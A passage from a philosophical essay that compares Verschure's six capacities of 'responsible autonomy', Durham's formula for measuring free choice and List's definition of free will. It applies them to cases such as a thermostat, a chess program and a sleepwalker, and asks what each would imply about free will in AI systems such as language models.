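Verschure, of Miguel Hernández University in Elche, Spain, published his proposal on 10 November 2026 in two papers in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*. According to EcoAvant's *Libre albedrío medible* (2026), his starting point is a mismatch in which much of neuroscience and philosophy treats free will as an illusion, while law and ethics treat people as responsible agents. He overstates how many philosophers call free will an illusion, since few of those in the PhilPapers survey denied free will. But he is right that lawmakers lack an agreed definition of an agent.

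He calls his replacement "responsible autonomy" and explains its six capacities with the example of somebody who finds a lost wallet while hurrying to work:

- Active decoupling is the ability to go beyond the immediate situation and imagine what is out of sight, such as the owner discovering the loss.
- Endogenous drive means that behaviour depends on the agent's own needs and goals as well as on outside stimuli. The finder may wonder if returning the wallet will make her late.
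- Latitude of choice is the ability to generate different courses of action, including new ones. She could look for the owner, go to the police or post a notice.
- Normative self-governance is the ability to infer what others expect and hold back behaviour that would break social norms.
- Diachronic integrity connects the present decision with commitments and values that the agent keeps over time. Someone who has always valued honesty is unlikely to keep the money.
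- Experiential ownership means that the agent experiences her thoughts, decisions and actions as her own.

Each capacity comes in degrees and can fail in its own way. *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia* (2026), a release from RUVID, a network of Valencian universities, explains that an action is freer the more the agent's own control mechanisms produced and adopted it.

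The second paper builds the capacities into an architecture called DACva (Distributed Adaptive Control of volition and agency). It has five levels of control, from regulating the body to representing other people and oneself. In its central loop, the system constructs possible courses of action for its situation, compares them and selects one. It then checks whether its confidence in the selected action and its commitment to it are high enough to go ahead. If they aren't, it generates new alternatives. After it acts, it stores the result as experience.

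This loop resembles the two-stage models of choice but adds a check before the agent acts. The check is sensible because it has the same effect as Alice going over a question several times.

Diachronic integrity is harder to accept as a component of freedom. Martin Luther was a friar who had vowed obedience to the Church when he refused to renounce his criticism of it. If freedom increases with loyalty to earlier commitments, his refusal was less free than giving in would have been, unless we count his newer commitment to his own reading of scripture and discount the vow. Verschure could say that diachronic integrity consists in taking one's commitments into account rather than always keeping them. That seems the better condition, but a test for it would have to distinguish a person who has reconsidered a commitment from one who has drifted away from it.

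### Durham's number

Durham (2020), in *A Formal Model for Adaptive Free Choice in Complex Systems*, assumes that some systems have a capacity for choice and measures how much freedom it gives them. He doesn't argue that anybody has free will.

In Durham's model, a choice is a process that takes a system from one macrostate to another. Someone at a refrigerator deciding between carrots and peppers is choosing between two processes, reaching for the carrots and reaching for the peppers. Each process must almost certainly lead to its own result, because choosing carrots would be pointless if the person could easily end up with peppers. Durham thinks that the parts of the world behave randomly at the smallest scale, but that many random parts can make a reliable whole, just as the share of heads settles near one half over enough tosses of a fair coin.

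Four of his seven axioms restrict free choices directly:

- A free choice leads almost certainly to its intended outcome.
- The options are few enough for the system to read them into its memory in a finite time.
- The options do not change while the system considers them and acts.
- The options are distinct.

The system must also give each option a weight that means something to it, using its memory of past experience. And it must take longer than some minimum time, because below that the act is only instinctive or minimally voluntary. The freedom of option *i* is then

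*ζᵢ* = *Cᵢ* × (1/*Kᵢ*) × *T* × Δ*ᵢ*

*Kᵢ* is the variance of the outcomes that follow from choosing *i*, so the formula gives higher values to reliable actions. *T* is the time the agent takes to read in and process the options. Δ*ᵢ* is the distance from *i* to the nearest other option, divided by the typical spread of the outcomes, and *Cᵢ* is a constant with units of one over time.

Suppose the carrots lie 30 centimetres from the peppers, and a hand that reaches for either lands with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. The variance is then 9, and the distance between the options is 30/3 = 10. If the person thinks for 2 seconds and we set *C* to 1 per second, the freedom of choosing carrots is

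1 × (1/9) × 2 × 10 ≈ 2.2

Durham calculates a person's free will by multiplying together the freedom of each of their choices. If a person makes the same choice on two days, the result is 2.2 × 2.2, or about 4.9.

The formula's result depends on the units. Measuring in millimetres instead of centimetres raises the variance from 9 to 900, so the freedom of the same choice falls to 0.022, and two days of choosing give about 0.0005. Each further choice therefore adds to her free will in centimetres but reduces it in millimetres. The formula needs a unitless scale for the outcomes or a constant that cancels the units.

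Adding a second carrot 3 centimetres from the first reduces the distance to the nearest option from 10 to 1, which cuts the freedom of choosing the first carrot to a tenth of what it was, although the peppers are still there. Durham says that a choice between two nearly identical carrots is less free than one between a carrot and a pepper, which is plausible. It is much less plausible that adding a second carrot takes away most of a person's freedom to prefer carrots to peppers.

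Thinking for 4 seconds instead of 2 would double the result. Durham himself doubts that a slower system is freer. He says a faster one may just be more efficient, and he leaves the question open.

The most serious problem is that the formula omits the weights. Durham calls them crucial because they record how much each option means to the agent, but they can affect *ζ* only through the time the agent spends assigning them. Somebody who loves carrots and somebody who assigns her weights by rolling a die get the same score if they take equally long. So the formula measures how reliable and distinct a person's options are, which is close to empowerment. Her reasons are covered only by the assumption that she has a capacity of choice.

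### The verdicts

The table applies the proposals to the six systems. List himself gives verdicts on the thermostat, the chess program, the diner and the sleepwalker. The other entries follow from the proposals' conditions, some less certainly than others.

| System | List | Verschure's capacities | Durham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive switch | No. Physics explains it without beliefs or goals. | No. It has none of the six. | No. It is one process with two possible outcomes, not a choice between processes. |
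| Chaotic pendulum | No. It pursues no goal. | No. It has none of the six. | No. It has no memory and weighs nothing. |
| Thermostat | No. The mechanical explanation is simpler. | No. It reacts only to the present temperature, and somebody else sets its goal. | No. It acts reliably but weighs nothing. |
| Chess program | No. A function from positions to positions explains it equally well. | Very little. It may look several moves ahead, but somebody else sets its goal. | Unclear. It scores distinct options and reliably plays one, but a fixed scoring rule does not draw on its own experience. |
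| Diner | Yes. His taste explains and controls his choice among several drinks. | Yes, to a high degree. He has all six, though this order hardly uses them. | Yes, if he thinks about it. An instant order from habit may take less than the minimum time. |
| Sleepwalker | No. His intentions do not control what he does in the way that a waking person's do. | Little. He may have some drive of his own, but he ignores other people's expectations and does not experience the act as his. | Probably not. He does not weigh options. |

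All three complete definitions rank the diner above the switch, which the negative definitions could not guarantee. They do so for different reasons, and Durham's is the least satisfactory because only his assumption about the capacity of choice excludes the switch. Without that assumption, his formula would give the switch a high score, since its two end states, open and closed, are perfectly distinct and reliable.

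Durham's verdict on the diner is also doubtful. In the refrigerator example, he says his choice of carrots was hardly free if his genes and history merely predisposed him to it, but may have been free if he consciously weighed his past experience against how he felt. The diner settled the question of alcohol long ago and doesn't need to think about it. A definition that counts him as less free for this has the same flaw as Hills's trade-off between a coherent self and freedom.

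The sleepwalker is a harder case for List than the table suggests. Some sleepwalkers get up, go to the kitchen and eat. "He wanted something to eat" explains this better than any description of his muscles, so by List's test we have some reason to treat him as an agent with a goal that controls what he does. To exclude this case, List needs to require that the goal belong to the person in the right way, or that the process behind it respond to enough reasons. The definition could take either condition from theories of control, such as Fischer and Ravizza's, but it currently contains neither.

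### Where the proposals disagree

For Verschure, the sleepwalker is less free partly because he does not experience his acts as his own. List thinks that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. He argues that a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly as we do but experiences nothing, could have goals, options and control. A being that had experiences but never chose anything would be conscious without free will. He accepts that free will would require consciousness if agency turned out to require it, but he prefers a definition that doesn't assume this.

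The size of the disagreement depends on what experiential ownership means. RUVID's release describes it as experiencing decisions as one's own, and then, "in short", as recognising oneself as the one who decides. These conditions differ, because a system could represent itself as the source of a decision, and use that representation to learn from the result, without feeling anything. Someone with a full description of the system could check whether it does this, and List could probably add the condition to his own definition easily. Whether the system feels that the decision is its own is a question about consciousness, and no accepted theory lets us answer it from a description of the system's parts. If Verschure means the feeling, we can check whether a system meets his definition only as well as the best theory of consciousness allows.

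All three definitions allow degrees of free will, but they disagree about what varies. List says that a system's agency, range of options and control can each be richer or narrower, but that a thermostat has no free will at all. Verschure grades each capacity separately, so comparing two systems requires a rule for combining the grades. The zombie, which scores 1 on five capacities and 0 on experiential ownership, is nearly as free as a person if the scores are averaged (about 0.83) and not free at all if they are multiplied (0).

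Durham multiplies the freedoms of a person's choices to get her total, by analogy with counting the possible outcomes of independent events. If she makes ten choices with a freedom of 2 and one with a freedom of 0.001, her total is 1,024 × 0.001, or about 1, the same as that of someone who has made a single choice with a freedom of 1. One compulsive act would therefore cancel ten free ones, which is wrong for an addict who freely chose her job, her friends and her clinic.

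Verschure and List disagree about moral norms, probably because they are describing different things. Verschure includes the ability to infer and respect other people's expectations. List leaves it out, consistent with his separation of free will from responsibility. On Verschure's account, a chimpanzee that is bad at inferring social expectations is less free than a person even when it is choosing between two pieces of fruit. That seems wrong if free will is about control over the choice, but right if free will is whatever makes an agent answerable to others. The name "responsible autonomy" suggests that Verschure is defining the latter. A reader who wants to explain behaviour has good reason to prefer List's definition.

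### What the proposals imply about AI

List asks what free will in an AI system would require, but he doesn't judge whether any current system has it. His framework attributes free will to the whole system, so a phone would not acquire free will by running an app, just as a person has free will but their brain does not.

List thinks we have good reasons to see many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. The main objection concerns large language models, which learn from text to predict the next word. Critics say such a model only produces statistically likely words and may contradict itself from one conversation to the next, so it has no stable beliefs. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's reply that accurate beliefs might be very useful for predicting words, so whether these models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

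Some systems act only when prompted, and Sven Nyholm has argued that we should therefore describe their agency as part of a collaboration with the humans who start and supervise them. List answers that a system may exhibit free will while carrying out a task and be dormant otherwise, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. Systems again differ by degree in how much initiative they take.

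Frank Martela uses the same three conditions as List but goes further, arguing in a 2025 paper that "generative agents utilizing large language models have functional free will". He distinguishes functional free will from physical free will. List objects to this distinction because it may suggest that the functional kind is inferior. In List's view, free will exists only at the level of agency.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy, partly because they work within the rigid limits of preprogrammed objectives. Whether a system's limits are rigid is a factual question, and the answer can vary between systems. The fact that somebody else supplied the objectives is a weaker reason, since nobody chooses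 the desires they start life with, and the manipulation cases don't settle how much the source of a desire matters.

Verschure draws a similar line between an autonomous agent and a tool whose goals and rules come from outside, but he also proposes a way to test which of the two a system is. His Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy, or ESRA, would assess the six capacities in both machines and living things. RUVID contrasts it with the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a human. ESRA examines the mechanisms behind behaviour, such as whether the system can generate its own alternatives and keep its commitments, whereas Lloyd's test relies on a decider's answers about itself. Examining mechanisms is the better approach for language models, because a model that has learned from human writing can describe deliberation fluently whether or not anything like it happens inside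 the model.

Experiments have tested only parts of this. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, whose 2023 study List cites, found that language models represent places and dates in a stable way, and that individual units track them. This supports the idea that the models have something like beliefs about the world, but it doesn't show that their goals control their actions. To test that, researchers would have to change only a system's goal state and check whether its actions changed to fit. Martela argues on philosophical grounds that such systems meet List's conditions, so his conclusion is only as strong as the evidence for each condition.

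ESRA is so far a proposal. DACva comes with suggested experiments and extends a theory of mind and brain that Verschure has developed for more than three decades. In *The Distributed Adaptive Control Theory of the Mind and Brain*, Verschure offers that theory as a candidate for a standard model of the human mind. RUVID reports that rehabilitation technology based on the theory has been used to treat thousands of stroke patients. This is some support for the theory as an account of how brains control bodies, but a treatment could work well even if the six capacities were the wrong definition of free will. In *The self in action*, Verschure (2019) announced preliminary data on an earlier version of the model, from epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted inside the skull, and an implementation of that version in an AI system with a body.

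Durham hopes his measure will eventually let people compare the freedom of machines and humans. Nobody can do that yet, because he has not determined the constant *C* or the form of the time function *T*, and he suspects both will have to come from experiments.
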